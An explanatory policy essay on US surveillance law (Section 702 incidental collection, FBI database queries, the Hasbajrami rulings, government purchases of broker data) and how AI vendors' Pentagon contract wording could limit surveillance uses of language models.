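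The communications that agencies collect on a target could cover most of the target's relationship with someone close to them, although PCLOB reassured readers that the agencies obtain only "scattered communications" between an American and a target. Gellman and colleagues found more than 800 pages of messages between a woman in Australia and a former boyfriend who had gone to Afghanistan to look for the Taliban. She told them she understood why the agencies had watched him, but not why the NSA kept her messages after the case had closed.

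### The government's defence and the critics' reply

The government argues, correctly, that it cannot monitor only one side of a conversation. Officials also told PCLOB that in terrorism cases, messages involving someone in the United States are among the "most important" the programme acquires. Some plots came to light because a previously unknown operative in the United States had been in contact with a suspect abroad. The board also thought that Section 702 would be a poor tool for repressing dissent, because an agency cannot use it to obtain all of an American's messages.

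The government answers privacy objections mainly by pointing to its minimization procedures. In 2014 the NSA by default had to delete Prism data within five years and upstream internet data within two. But agencies did not typically delete Americans' messages any earlier, even if the messages contained no foreign intelligence. The NSA's general counsel, Raj De, testified that the agency generally did not try to remove irrelevant personal content, because one analyst cannot easily know what another will find relevant.

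Two of the board's five members, David Medine and Patricia Wald, wanted agencies to purge irrelevant information about Americans when a search retrieved it, if not sooner. Their proposal matters more now that a model can easily read years of family correspondence.

Critics reply that incidental collection is not accidental, because everyone foresees it. At a board hearing in March 2014, a questioner described it as "not accidental, it's intentional." Robert Litt, ODNI's general counsel, agreed with the first half: "It is not accidental, it is not inadvertent." The blog emptywheel accused Litt of redefining "incidental" so that he could deny that the government was intentionally wiretapping Americans, which the law forbids.

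This goes too far as a reading of Section 702, which mainly forbids agencies to *target* Americans intentionally. An agency can knowingly acquire a person's messages without having selected that person. The criticism of the vocabulary is fair, though, because few people who heard that the NSA had collected Americans' messages "incidentally" would guess that officials expect to get those messages and value some of them highly. Goitein (2026) writes in the Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government "evade privacy protections and spy on Americans". Litt would presumably reject that description but accept most of the facts behind it.

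### What "intentionally" permits in OpenAI's contract

In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken OpenAI's March amendment, because the government generally treats its surveillance of Americans under Executive Order 12333 as incidental. For example, US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent were American, the military obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally".

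How much the word excuses depends on the degree of fault it requires. US criminal law commonly distinguishes four degrees. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, set them out in its 1962 Model Penal Code. A person acts purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will happen. They act recklessly if they ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk they are aware of, and negligently if they are unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. Contracts do not have to use these categories, but a drafter can borrow them.

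Suppose a military office has location records from a travel app and, to identify arms smugglers, asks a model to trace every phone that visited a foreign port. Some of the phones belong to American tourists. Each row of the table sets a stricter standard for the office than the one above it, and also covers the conduct in all the rows above.

| If the clause forbids tracking Americans… | The office breaches it when… |
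|---|---|
| Purposely | it runs the search in order to follow Americans |
| Knowingly | it is practically certain that the search will trace Americans |
| Recklessly | it knows that Americans may well be in the data and makes no effort to exclude them |
| Negligently | it never considers whether Americans are in the data, though a careful office would have checked |

"Intentionally" could have either of the first two meanings. The Model Penal Code treats it as a synonym for "purposely". The law of civil wrongs usually counts a result as intended if the person was substantially certain it would happen, and Judge Bates used much the same reasoning in 2011 about the NSA's collection of domestic messages. A judge interpreting the contract could choose either meaning, although "deliberate" in the amendment's second sentence points towards purpose. If the judge chose purpose, the office could track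 the tourists' phones as long as it was really looking for smugglers.

Replacing "intentionally" with "knowingly" would cover the tourists but also prohibit too much. Almost any large set of foreign communications includes some Americans, and everyone involved knows it. If having a model read those messages counted as surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon could hardly use the model for foreign intelligence.

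A better clause would apply the standard to what the model produces. The Pentagon could run the model on mixed data but would breach the contract if it knowingly or recklessly used the model to produce a profile, summary or location history of an American without a court order. The office could still search for smugglers if it first removed phones that appeared to be American and deleted the results for any it had missed.

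Recklessness is probably the right standard for such a clause, because agencies have known about the risk of incidental collection for as long as Section 702 has existed. A negligence standard would protect more people and be easier to apply, since nobody would have to prove what an analyst was thinking. But it would make the Pentagon liable for honest oversights, and the Pentagon is unlikely to accept that after refusing Anthropic's two exceptions. A developer could get much of the same benefit by listing the required precautions in the contract, so that a dispute would be about whether the office took them.

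### Whom "domestic" and "U.S. person" leave out

If "U.S. person" in OpenAI's amendment has its FISA meaning, the amendment leaves out many visa holders and undocumented residents. But FISA's definition, as ODNI sets it out, includes most companies incorporated in the United States and some associations. On that reading, the amendment would protect a German carmaker's American subsidiary but not a German engineer who works there on a visa.

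Surveillance law is broader in this respect. Section 702 forbids agencies from targeting anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality. PCLOB also thought that foreigners in the country temporarily and voluntarily "likely possess Fourth Amendment rights". The Pentagon must still obey these laws under the contract, so the engineer has some protection. But the amendment's additions to existing law don't cover her, including any limit on tracking people through purchased data.

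An American who lives in Berlin remains a U.S. person, and an agency generally needs an individual FISA court order based on probable cause to target her. But surveillance of her in Germany may not be "domestic". The amendment's first sentence uses that word, while its second prohibits deliberate tracking of U.S. persons without mentioning where they are. Since the second sentence only explains the first, a government lawyer could argue that it has the same geographical limit. Deleting "domestic" from the first sentence would remove the doubt.

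Analysts can also mistake an American abroad for a foreigner. Gellman and colleagues found one analyst who judged a target to be foreign because the target wrote emails in a foreign language, and others who could presume that anyone on a foreigner's chat contact list was also foreign. PCLOB describes a more careful official procedure, in which analysts consult several sources and two senior colleagues approve each decision. The leaked files suggest that analysts did not always follow it well.

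Neither process would be practical for every person when a model sorts a database of millions in an afternoon. A usage policy therefore needs a default for people whose nationality is unknown. The agencies' search rules already contain presumptions for such cases. A developer that wants a cautious rule should require the customer to treat these people as protected until the customer has evidence that they are not.

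### Should a ban depend on nationality?

A government has far less power over foreigners abroad than over people at home. It can arrest them, tax them and take away their licences, and it depends on their votes. An administration that can assemble files on its domestic opponents may use them to stay in power. Congress passed FISA partly because politically motivated surveillance had come to light in the 1970s. The NSA poses much less of this danger to a voter in Brazil. Foreign intelligence work consists largely of watching foreigners without their consent, so a developer that wants to support it has to give foreigners less protection.

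The argument about power favours a rule based on residence over one based on nationality. An undocumented worker in Texas and a foreign student at a protest in New York are as exposed to the US government's power as their neighbours, and the government can also deport them. A ban that covers only surveillance of US persons leaves out some of the people with the most to fear from it.

Foreigners abroad also have a claim to privacy. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which recognises privacy as a human right, and people in qualifying countries can seek redress if US agencies violate the privacy safeguards in Executive Order 14086. The Australian woman whose letters the NSA kept lost as much privacy as an American would have. The fact that every state spies on foreigners, which defenders of the agencies often cite, is a good reason to let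 the NSA watch arms dealers and foreign ministries but a poor reason to keep a private citizen's love letters.

A nationality rule is also awkward to apply, because records seldom state a person's nationality. The customer has to guess, or have the model examine people more closely, including those the rule protects. Broader protection is possible in at least some areas. By policy, the NSA also masks the identities of people from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to Gellman and colleagues. But an agency gives up much less by masking a name in a report than by forgoing the analysis.

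A developer could forbid surveillance of anyone in the United States, and of U.S. persons anywhere, unless a court has approved it. For other foreigners abroad, it could let an agency use the model on people the agency has individually selected, but not to profile or rank a whole population. The Pentagon could probably accept that limit for Section 702 data, since the law already requires individual targets. It would be more likely to object where Executive Order 12333 allows bulk collection, because agencies often collect data in bulk to find people they did not know to look for.

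## Is searching stored data a new act of surveillance?

US courts disagree about whether searching stored data is a new act of surveillance. The FISA court lets agencies search Section 702 data for an American's messages without a warrant, while a federal trial court in Brooklyn has held that the Fourth Amendment requires one unless an exception applies. A developer's policy has to take a position too, because agencies can use a language model to do the searching.

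Under FISA, an agency runs a query when it uses "one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or about U.S. persons from its unminimized Section 702 data. The definition covers both contents and "noncontents", such as who wrote to whom and when. The FBI's procedures omit the reference to U.S. persons, so a search for a foreigner also counts. A U.S.-person query uses a term, such as a name or phone number, that is reasonably likely to identify a U.S. person. These definitions, and much of the public evidence on how the FBI applies them, come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

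### One search at the FBI

The FBI would not normally hold the chemicals broker's emails to the cousin in Ohio, because generally only the NSA and CIA receive raw data from the drugs programme. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to a full national security investigation it has already opened. PCLOB staff put those targets at about 3 per cent of all Section 702 targets in 2025. Suppose instead the FBI is investigating a foreign hacking group, and a tip suggests that the group has been writing to an engineer at an Ohio water company. An agent wants to know whether the engineer is a victim or an accomplice, and decides to search the stored data for her email address.

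The agent must first choose to include Section 702 data, which the FBI's main database leaves out by default, and must label the address as a U.S.-person term. The search must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence, the agent must have specific facts suggesting that it will, and the term must be tailored to avoid bringing up unrelated material. The agent writes those facts down and gets an FBI lawyer's approval before running the search. The agent can skip the approval if the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury.

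The FBI's deputy director must approve any search for an elected official, a candidate, a political organisation or a journalist. A lawyer must approve searches for religious organisations and their leaders, and all "batch" searches, which run many terms at once. The law bars political appointees from approving batch searches or searches on sensitive subjects. However, the FBI told the inspector general that Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in 2025 without having been a career FBI employee, held a career appointment. On that reading, the bar did not apply to him, which weakens it for the searches where political motives are the biggest worry.

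If the search finds anything, the agent may read the engineer's messages to and from the hackers. No judge is involved. The agent doesn't get her whole mailbox, since the database holds only what the government acquired by targeting foreigners. With narrow exceptions, the agent also can't search solely for evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers and an FBI audit office both review the search afterwards. The 2024 law required the department's audit only until April 2026, and the inspector general urged the department to continue.

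### The searches that led to these rules

Most of these steps respond to earlier failures. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI had repeatedly made improper searches, and that its procedures, as it applied them, were therefore inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment. Further violations in 2020 and 2021 included searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case the agents lacked specific facts suggesting that the data would contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) also reports searches for journalists, political commentators and a congressional chief of staff, and the ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse* reports one for a sitting state judge.

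Many of the violations had mundane causes. Justice Department lawyers blamed "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. Until 2021 the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data unless an agent opted out, so some agents searched it without knowing. Batch searches made mistakes worse, because one poor justification could cover thousands of people. But misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the searches aimed at ordinary crime. From 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches of that kind, and the FBI never applied for one. The court said it "strains credulity" that the FBI had run no such searches on Americans in three months, as the government had reported.

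A search can harm people even when it is careless rather than malicious. The FBI searched a foreign intelligence database for the names of people who had donated to a politician. The agent had misunderstood the rules, but few of the donors would feel much better knowing that.

### How the count fell

The table shows the estimated number of U.S.-person queries by the FBI. The figures through 2024 are ODNI's, which the inspector general reproduces. The last figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported on the letter.

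| Year to November | Queries | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Batch searches in one investigation of foreign hackers caused most of the increase |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with Section 702 data excluded by default and lawyers approving large batches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers had to approve all batches from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers had to approve every U.S.-person query from April |
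| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switched off a search filter that had gone unlogged, then began logging it |

Older reports give higher numbers for the same years. The FBI first disclosed up to 3.4 million queries for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that the FBI then stopped counting every search and began reporting a figure closer to the number of Americans it had searched for. The table apparently uses the newer method for the earlier years too. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 would show a fall of more than 70 per cent, but the like-for-like fall was about 50 per cent.

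Even so, most of the decline is probably real. The steepest drop began in late 2021, and two changes made between June and August of that year would be expected to cause one. The 2025 figure is about a third higher than the year before, an increase ODNI described as slight, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Searches on sensitive subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious groups rose much faster, from 227 to 839. That rise deserves an explanation, but it isn't proof of political spying, since a senator may be in the total because foreign hackers attacked her office.

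Reported compliance is high. PCLOB staff found that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's U.S.-person queries between April and November 2024 followed the rules, and the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 98.9 per cent. Some officials worry that the FBI now searches too little. They told the inspector general that paperwork and repeated audits put agents off searching, and that colleagues spoke of "FISA jail" for those who made mistakes. The concern is plausible, but the evidence for it is second-hand. None of the agents interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves, and nobody had studied why the number of queries fell.

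### Should a court approve each search?

The oversight board split on this question in September 2023. All five members considered Section 702 valuable, but the board also warned of "significant privacy and civil liberties risks", especially from searches for Americans and batch searches (quoted in Reason, 2026). The three-member majority, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, thought the government had shown little value in most of the FBI's searches for Americans. They wanted Congress to require FISA court approval for each U.S.-person search, with exceptions such as emergencies. For foreign intelligence searches, the court would have applied the agencies' existing standard rather than the stricter test of probable cause.

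Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno dissented. They agreed that the FBI needed reform, but argued that court approval would be too slow and burdensome and would in practice end many searches that help stop attacks. They preferred tighter internal controls, which is roughly what Congress chose the following year.

The favourable staff report of April 2026 doesn't show that the board changed its mind, because every member of the 2023 majority has since left. The staff did have newer compliance data than the 2023 board. They also reported that searches for Americans had helped avert several threats to life and infrastructure, though most of the details are classified.

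The 2024 law turned many existing FBI policies into statute. It added approval for every U.S.-person query, the Justice Department audit and the near-total ban on searches purely for evidence of crime. A House amendment to require a warrant failed in a 212-212 tie. Three bills introduced since then would require a warrant, and the civil society groups that wrote to Congress on 12 November asked for a warrant or other court order. Baratta reports that Representative Himes expects a renewal under the new Congress would produce "a very different 702".

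Opponents of a warrant argue first that the current rules work. Klein (2026) made that case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January, citing the inspector general's finding that violations had fallen substantially. Goitein (2026) answered in testimony dated the same day that the true rate of violations is unknown because the FBI had failed to track one of its search methods.

They also argue that a warrant would come too late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), ODNI maintains that agencies often search stored data for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not have probable cause. If the engineer is a victim, for example, the FBI will never have probable cause to think her a criminal or a foreign agent, yet it has a good reason to find out what the hackers sent her. It could ask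 for her consent, but that would be unwise while she might be an accomplice.

The older objection that warrants would overwhelm the courts is much weaker now that reported searches number in the thousands. Just Security notes that, under most proposals, the FBI could first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, and would need a warrant only to read the messages. According to government statistics, that check would remove between 62 and 98 per cent of applications. With 7,413 queries a year, the 2025 figure, that would leave between about 150 and 2,800 applications.

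The 2023 majority's proposal seems a reasonable answer to the problem of the engineer. A judge with no stake in the investigation would ask whether the agent had specific facts suggesting that the search would find foreign intelligence. The agent must already write those facts down for an FBI lawyer. Many reformers would consider this too weak because it isn't a warrant. Neither the proposal nor a warrant requirement would protect foreigners, whose messages agencies could still search without going to court.

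### The *Hasbajrami* rulings

Authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in September 2011 as he was boarding a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew the plea and tried to exclude the evidence. When the judge refused, he pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal.

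In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government did not need a warrant to collect a defendant's emails with foreign targets. But it considered searching the stored emails for information about him "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right. The court relied partly on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. It also feared that unlimited searches of such a large store would resemble a general warrant, the open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The court did not know what searches the agencies had run, so it sent the case back to the lower court.

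In a ruling made public in January 2025, the trial court held that searching stored data for a U.S. person presumptively requires a warrant, because otherwise the government could build up a store of Americans' messages and search it on demand. The government invoked the foreign intelligence exception, which applies when a search goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would hinder the collection of urgent information. The court agreed that the searches went beyond ordinary law enforcement. But it rejected the claim that a warrant would have hindered them, because they had taken place over many months and the government had not explained what harm getting a warrant would have caused. The court still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith.

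The government argues more broadly that an agency may look again at what it has lawfully obtained. Detectives don't need a warrant to reread their own case files. The FISA court has continued to approve warrantless searches of such data, holding in 2024 that the procedures as a whole satisfy the Fourth Amendment. An earlier unpublished ruling went further and held that searching the stored data "is not a separate search."

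The comparison with case files works if the police built the file by investigating the person they are now looking up. It works less well for the engineer, because no official had any reason to suspect her when the government acquired her messages. The Second Circuit distinguished an FBI agent checking the bureau's own files from one searching the much larger databases of other agencies. That distinction helps the FBI, which holds only a small share of Section 702 data, more than it helps the NSA.

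A second appeal was pending in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service expects that if the Second Circuit agrees with the trial court, the FISA court could still permit these searches, but trial judges in the circuit could exclude the resulting evidence. The ruling may also have less effect than it appears to, since critics note that the government could start claiming that its searches are urgent.

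The same database search for an American can be lawful according to the FISA court and unconstitutional according to a judge in Brooklyn. The government would presumably follow the FISA court, which approves its procedures, so a developer's "any lawful use" contract would allow the search.

### Filters that nobody logged as searches

The unlogged tool that Goitein raised was a filter in the FBI's main database. An agent could select a target's email address or phone number, open a list of the "participants" who had been in touch with that target, and pick one to see that person's messages without typing a name. The FBI did not treat selecting a participant as a query, so the system did not require a justification or approval and kept no record.

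Justice Department lawyers learned about the filter around August 2024 and told the FISA court. They eventually concluded that choosing a participant was a query, and had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025. The FBI later restored it with the usual prompts and logging. But the earlier choices weren't recorded, so nobody can say how many were searches for Americans. The official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low by an unknown amount.

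The department assessed that "most, but not necessarily all" of these searches would have met the basic standard, because the filter only narrowed the results of a search the agent had already run. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, takes a similarly relaxed view of the episode. This view has some merit, since an agent who may read everything a hacker wrote may presumably read the hacker's letters to the engineer.

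In practice, though, the hacker might have 800 correspondents, and no agent would read all their messages. The filter let the agent go straight to one American's messages, just as searching for her name would. Congress had just required a written reason and approval from an FBI supervisor or lawyer for searches by name. The department accepted that the filtered searches had probably broken those rules, even where they met the basic standard.

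The dispute grew in 2026 with the FISA court's current opinion on Section 702, which is dated 17 March and still classified. According to The American Prospect (2026), The New York Times reported that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages, and that the agencies would have to redesign them to meet the query rules. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, describes a second FBI filter that the Justice Department had apparently accepted, and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) says the tools narrow results without searching for a specific target.

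Senator Wyden, who has read the opinion, wrote to colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). In another letter, he complained that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. Wyden is a committed critic of the programme, but few others who describe the ruling in public know what it contains. The administration could answer him by publishing it. Its own 180-day period for reviewing such rulings ended on 13 September, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), and Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the continued secrecy is itself illegal.

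### When an analyst asks for "unusual contacts"

Suppose an analyst gives an AI system access to the hacking group's stored messages and asks it to find "unusual contacts". It lists twelve people and briefly describes each one's dealings with the group. Four are Americans, including the engineer. The analyst never typed a name or picked one from a list.

Whether this is a query under FISA depends partly on how the system works. If it writes its own database searches, looking up one address after another, those addresses are terms, and nothing in the definition requires a human to choose them. If it uses semantic search, it represents each message as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, then retrieves the messages closest in meaning to the analyst's request. The system is then using the analyst's own words to retrieve messages, so those words are fairly clearly terms too.

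The harder case is a model that reads every message and reports whatever looks odd. A government lawyer could argue that the analyst has used no term to retrieve anything, since the model looked at the whole collection. The Justice Department's conclusion about the participants filter supports the opposite conclusion, because it depended on what the tool did for the agent and not on whether the agent typed something. The better view is that this is also a query, but the department could distinguish the two cases because the filter at least involved choosing a particular person. The secret opinion of March 2026 may well bear on this, but a developer drafting a contract now can't read it.

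Classifying the request as a query triggers only some of the safeguards, because it is probably not a *U.S.-person* query. The words "unusual contacts" do not identify anyone. An FBI agent who made the request would still need a foreign intelligence purpose and a factual basis, and the phrase might be too vague to meet the requirement to tailor the search. But the agent would not need a lawyer's approval or a written justification, and the four Americans would not appear in the annual statistics. An agent who searched for the engineer's address would need both the approval and the justification to see the same messages, and that search would be counted in the statistics.

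If the system noticed the engineer and then ran a search using her address, the rules would apply again. That would be a U.S.-person query, and at the FBI the system would have to wait for a lawyer to approve it. An agent that runs hundreds of searches from one instruction also looks much like a batch job. The 2024 law requires a lawyer's approval for "batch job technology (or successor tool)", and "successor tool" could easily cover such an agent. Both rules apply only to the FBI. The other agencies have their own procedures for U.S.-person terms, which have the same weakness when a search uses no such term.

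The reasoning in *Hasbajrami* applies only in part. The Second Circuit was concerned that a search lets the government gather information about a person it is already investigating, but here the government has no particular person in mind. The court's worry about general warrants fits better, since the request amounts to looking through everyone's messages for someone worth investigating.

### What policy wording would cover

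Anthropic's published policy handles the example better than the statute does. It forbids tracking people's communications and associations without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data", whether or not the user named those people. A list of individuals with a summary of whom they wrote to very probably falls under this ban. The exemption for aggregated analysis would not apply, because the output is about identifiable people. The main uncertainty is still whether the policy binds the agency at all.

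OpenAI's amendment is less likely to cover the analyst's request. The analyst wanted the hackers' contacts and did not set out to find Americans, so any tracking was arguably not "intentional" or "deliberate". A single request also may not count as tracking or monitoring.

A contract could avoid these problems by defining a search by its result, for example as "any term, filter, prompt or automated process that singles out a protected person's communications, whether or not the user named that person". This definition would cover the typed name, the list of participants and the request for unusual contacts, and would prevent disputes over whether a prompt is a "term".

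On its own, the clause would cover too much, because almost any useful question about a foreign group could return information about an American. The contract could let the model run the search but require it to withhold protected people's identities and messages until the analyst has the approval that a search by name would require. The analyst would learn that the group had four apparent American contacts and could then seek approval to see who they are and what they wrote. Hiding only the names would not be enough, since a summary of an engineer's emails about a particular water plant would identify her without her name.

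Agencies would object that this brings back the delays that officials already blame for the fall in searches. An exception for threats to life, like the one in the 2024 law, would cover urgent cases. The clause should also exempt audits. In 2023 the oversight board recommended that the FBI explore machine learning to help check its own searches, and a model can't detect improper searches for Americans without examining some of those searches.

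Models could also weaken existing safeguards without anyone changing the rules. The FBI's audit office has developed a training tool called Query Assistant, which scores the risk that a proposed search breaks the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the tool's developers are exploring machine learning to help agents write their justifications. This could reduce careless errors. But the FISA court doubted in 2021 that picking a reason from a drop-down menu amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI then made agents write their own. A model that can produce a plausible reason for any search would bring back the same problem in a form that is harder to notice. A contract that requires a justification should require the analyst to supply the facts and forbid using the model to invent them.

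## What about data that is bought or already public?

Agencies can buy information instead of intercepting it. Companies sell records of Americans' phone locations, web browsing and purchases, and the government holds that it can buy these records without a warrant. As of March 2026, no independent court had ruled on that position, according to Laperruque. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon reportedly ended over purchased data. The records often come without names, but language models can now identify many of the people in them for a few dollars each.

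### From a phone app to an agency

Suppose the engineer at the Ohio water company installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. Advertising software in the app sends her coordinates and the time to other companies, along with an advertising identifier, which is a string of characters that stands for her phone. A data broker buys such records from many apps, combines them and sells the result. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes one broker's file, obtained by journalists, that held more than 50 billion location points from 12 million US phones. Other brokers trade in browsing histories, loyalty-card purchases, insurance claims and public records.

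Intelligence agencies call this commercially available information. An advisory panel's report for ODNI (2022) applied the term to data that an agency buys, gets through a free trial, or searches under a licence without taking a copy. A contract that covers only data an agency "acquires" might therefore miss data that stays on the broker's servers.

Several US agencies are known to have bought personal data. Customs and Border Protection bought phone locations from a broker called Venntel. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that records obtained by the ACLU contained hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could access. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and that its staff had received permission to search the US portion five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden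 published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet traffic, but not its contents. Some of those records covered connections entirely within the United States. US Special Operations Command bought the prayer-app data described earlier.

In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the data broker Venntel and its parent company for unlawfully selling location data that showed visits to sensitive places. "Any lawful use" language does not make clear whether an agency may use data that the broker had no right to sell.

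### Does the Fourth Amendment apply to a purchase?

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of a phone's location records from its carrier, so they generally need a warrant. Yet, as the panel noted in its report for ODNI, the same kind of information about millions of Americans "is openly for sale to the general public". Agency policies therefore treat it as publicly available and allow agencies to buy it.

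The executive branch has never published its full legal reasoning, but the main argument is familiar. In *Carpenter*, police used a court order to make the carrier hand over its records, whereas a purchase compels nobody. Police can generally buy what any member of the public can buy. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain the broker, which gathered the data for its own commercial reasons. People can hardly expect their movements to stay private if anyone can buy a record of them. According to *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024), most government bodies that have considered the question think a purchase is a valid way around the constitutional limits, although some disagree.

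Tokson disputes the assumption that the amendment can never apply to a purchase. The reasoning in *Carpenter* depended on how much the records reveal and whether the phone's owner had really chosen to share them, and buying the records changes neither. It would be strange if police needed a warrant to get the engineer's movements from her carrier but could buy a more precise record from a broker without one.

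The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthened this argument. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the bank. Google supplied location data without names, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users. The Court held in June that obtaining the data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. It did not exempt the steps before Google supplied names. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people who do ordinary things on a phone are not sharing private information that "then can be freely passed on to the government".

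Government lawyers can still argue that buying data is different from compelling a company to hand it over. The majority wrote about police who "demand" information, and an agency that pays a willing seller demands nothing. Kagan also stressed that Google's users consult their location history as a personal journal, which nobody does with a broker's file. The journal argument is weak because *Carpenter* protected carrier records that most customers never see. The lack of compulsion is a stronger argument. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* suggests asking whether a person meant the company to have the data or merely left it in the company's care. The engineer gave the app her location to get a forecast, so her case arguably falls between the two.

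The case for requiring a warrant now seems stronger, but a ruling may take years, because people seldom learn that an agency has bought data about them and intelligence work seldom leads to a trial where a defendant could object. Meanwhile, agencies may be buying more data. Google moved its location histories onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that federal agencies are buying advertising data to run equivalent searches without a warrant.

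### The agencies' own rules, and Congress

The advisory panel wrote its report in January 2022 for Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, whose office released a partly declassified version in June 2023. The panel followed the agencies' own view of the law without analysing it independently, but still concluded that public availability was "no longer a good proxy for non-sensitive information". Data for sale now covers nearly everyone, in detail that agencies could once get only by targeting someone for a reason. CBS News quoted the panel's warning that even properly controlled use could give the government a power to look into private lives that "may exceed our constitutional traditions". The panel also found the data clearly useful for intelligence and noted that foreign governments can buy it too.

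Baumohl (2023), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were buying, what kinds, or what they were doing with it. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed. The agencies may keep better records now, but a customer cannot reliably promise a developer that it will keep a model away from purchased data unless it can list that data.

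ODNI issued a framework for such data in May 2024 and later replaced it with a signed memorandum, *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024). The memorandum sets requirements for assessing, approving, safeguarding and reporting on sensitive commercial data, and ODNI amended it in February 2025, according to AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026), a page on an unofficial policy-tracking site.

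The framework appears to have survived the change of administration. In January 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* still listed it, under a notice that all such policies were under review. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), issued on 7 May, set the service's own rules for complying with it. The review could have changed the framework since then. The framework does not require a warrant, the director can rewrite it, and it binds only the intelligence community, which does not include Customs and Border Protection or an ordinary military command.

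In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 for a stricter rule, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025.

### How harmless records become a profile

ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data people see as "not especially sensitive on its own" can raise significant privacy concerns when combined. For the engineer's phone, for example, the broker's file contains only an identifier, coordinates and times, and each record alone could belong to almost anyone.

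| What the records show | What a model can infer | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The phone spends most nights at one house | Her home | She is looking after a friend's house |
| It spends weekdays at a water treatment plant | Her workplace | She works for a contractor on the site |
| Property records give two names for the house, and the plant's website lists one of them | Her name | The phone belongs to a colleague who lodges with her |
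| It is at a mosque most Friday afternoons | Her faith | She drives an elderly neighbour there |
| Two other phones often travel from the mosque to her house | Her associates | They belong to the neighbour's family |

*HoWDe* (2025) presents a conventional algorithm for finding the home and workplace, so this step does not require a language model. The step in the third row used to be the laborious one, because someone had to search registers and websites, compare candidates and decide whether the evidence was good enough. In a 2007 experiment with GPS records from 172 drivers, a researcher using an online phone directory could name only about 5 per cent of them.

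Thees and colleagues gave that work to AI agents. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone records around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace, adding invented leisure stops as noise. The system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, located the two places and looked up the home in a national buildings register. If the home was in a large block of flats, the system could stop there. Otherwise it searched directories, employers' websites and social media for a resident who also fitted the workplace. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Those 18 were 72 per cent of the 25 volunteers the researchers judged identifiable from public sources. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average.

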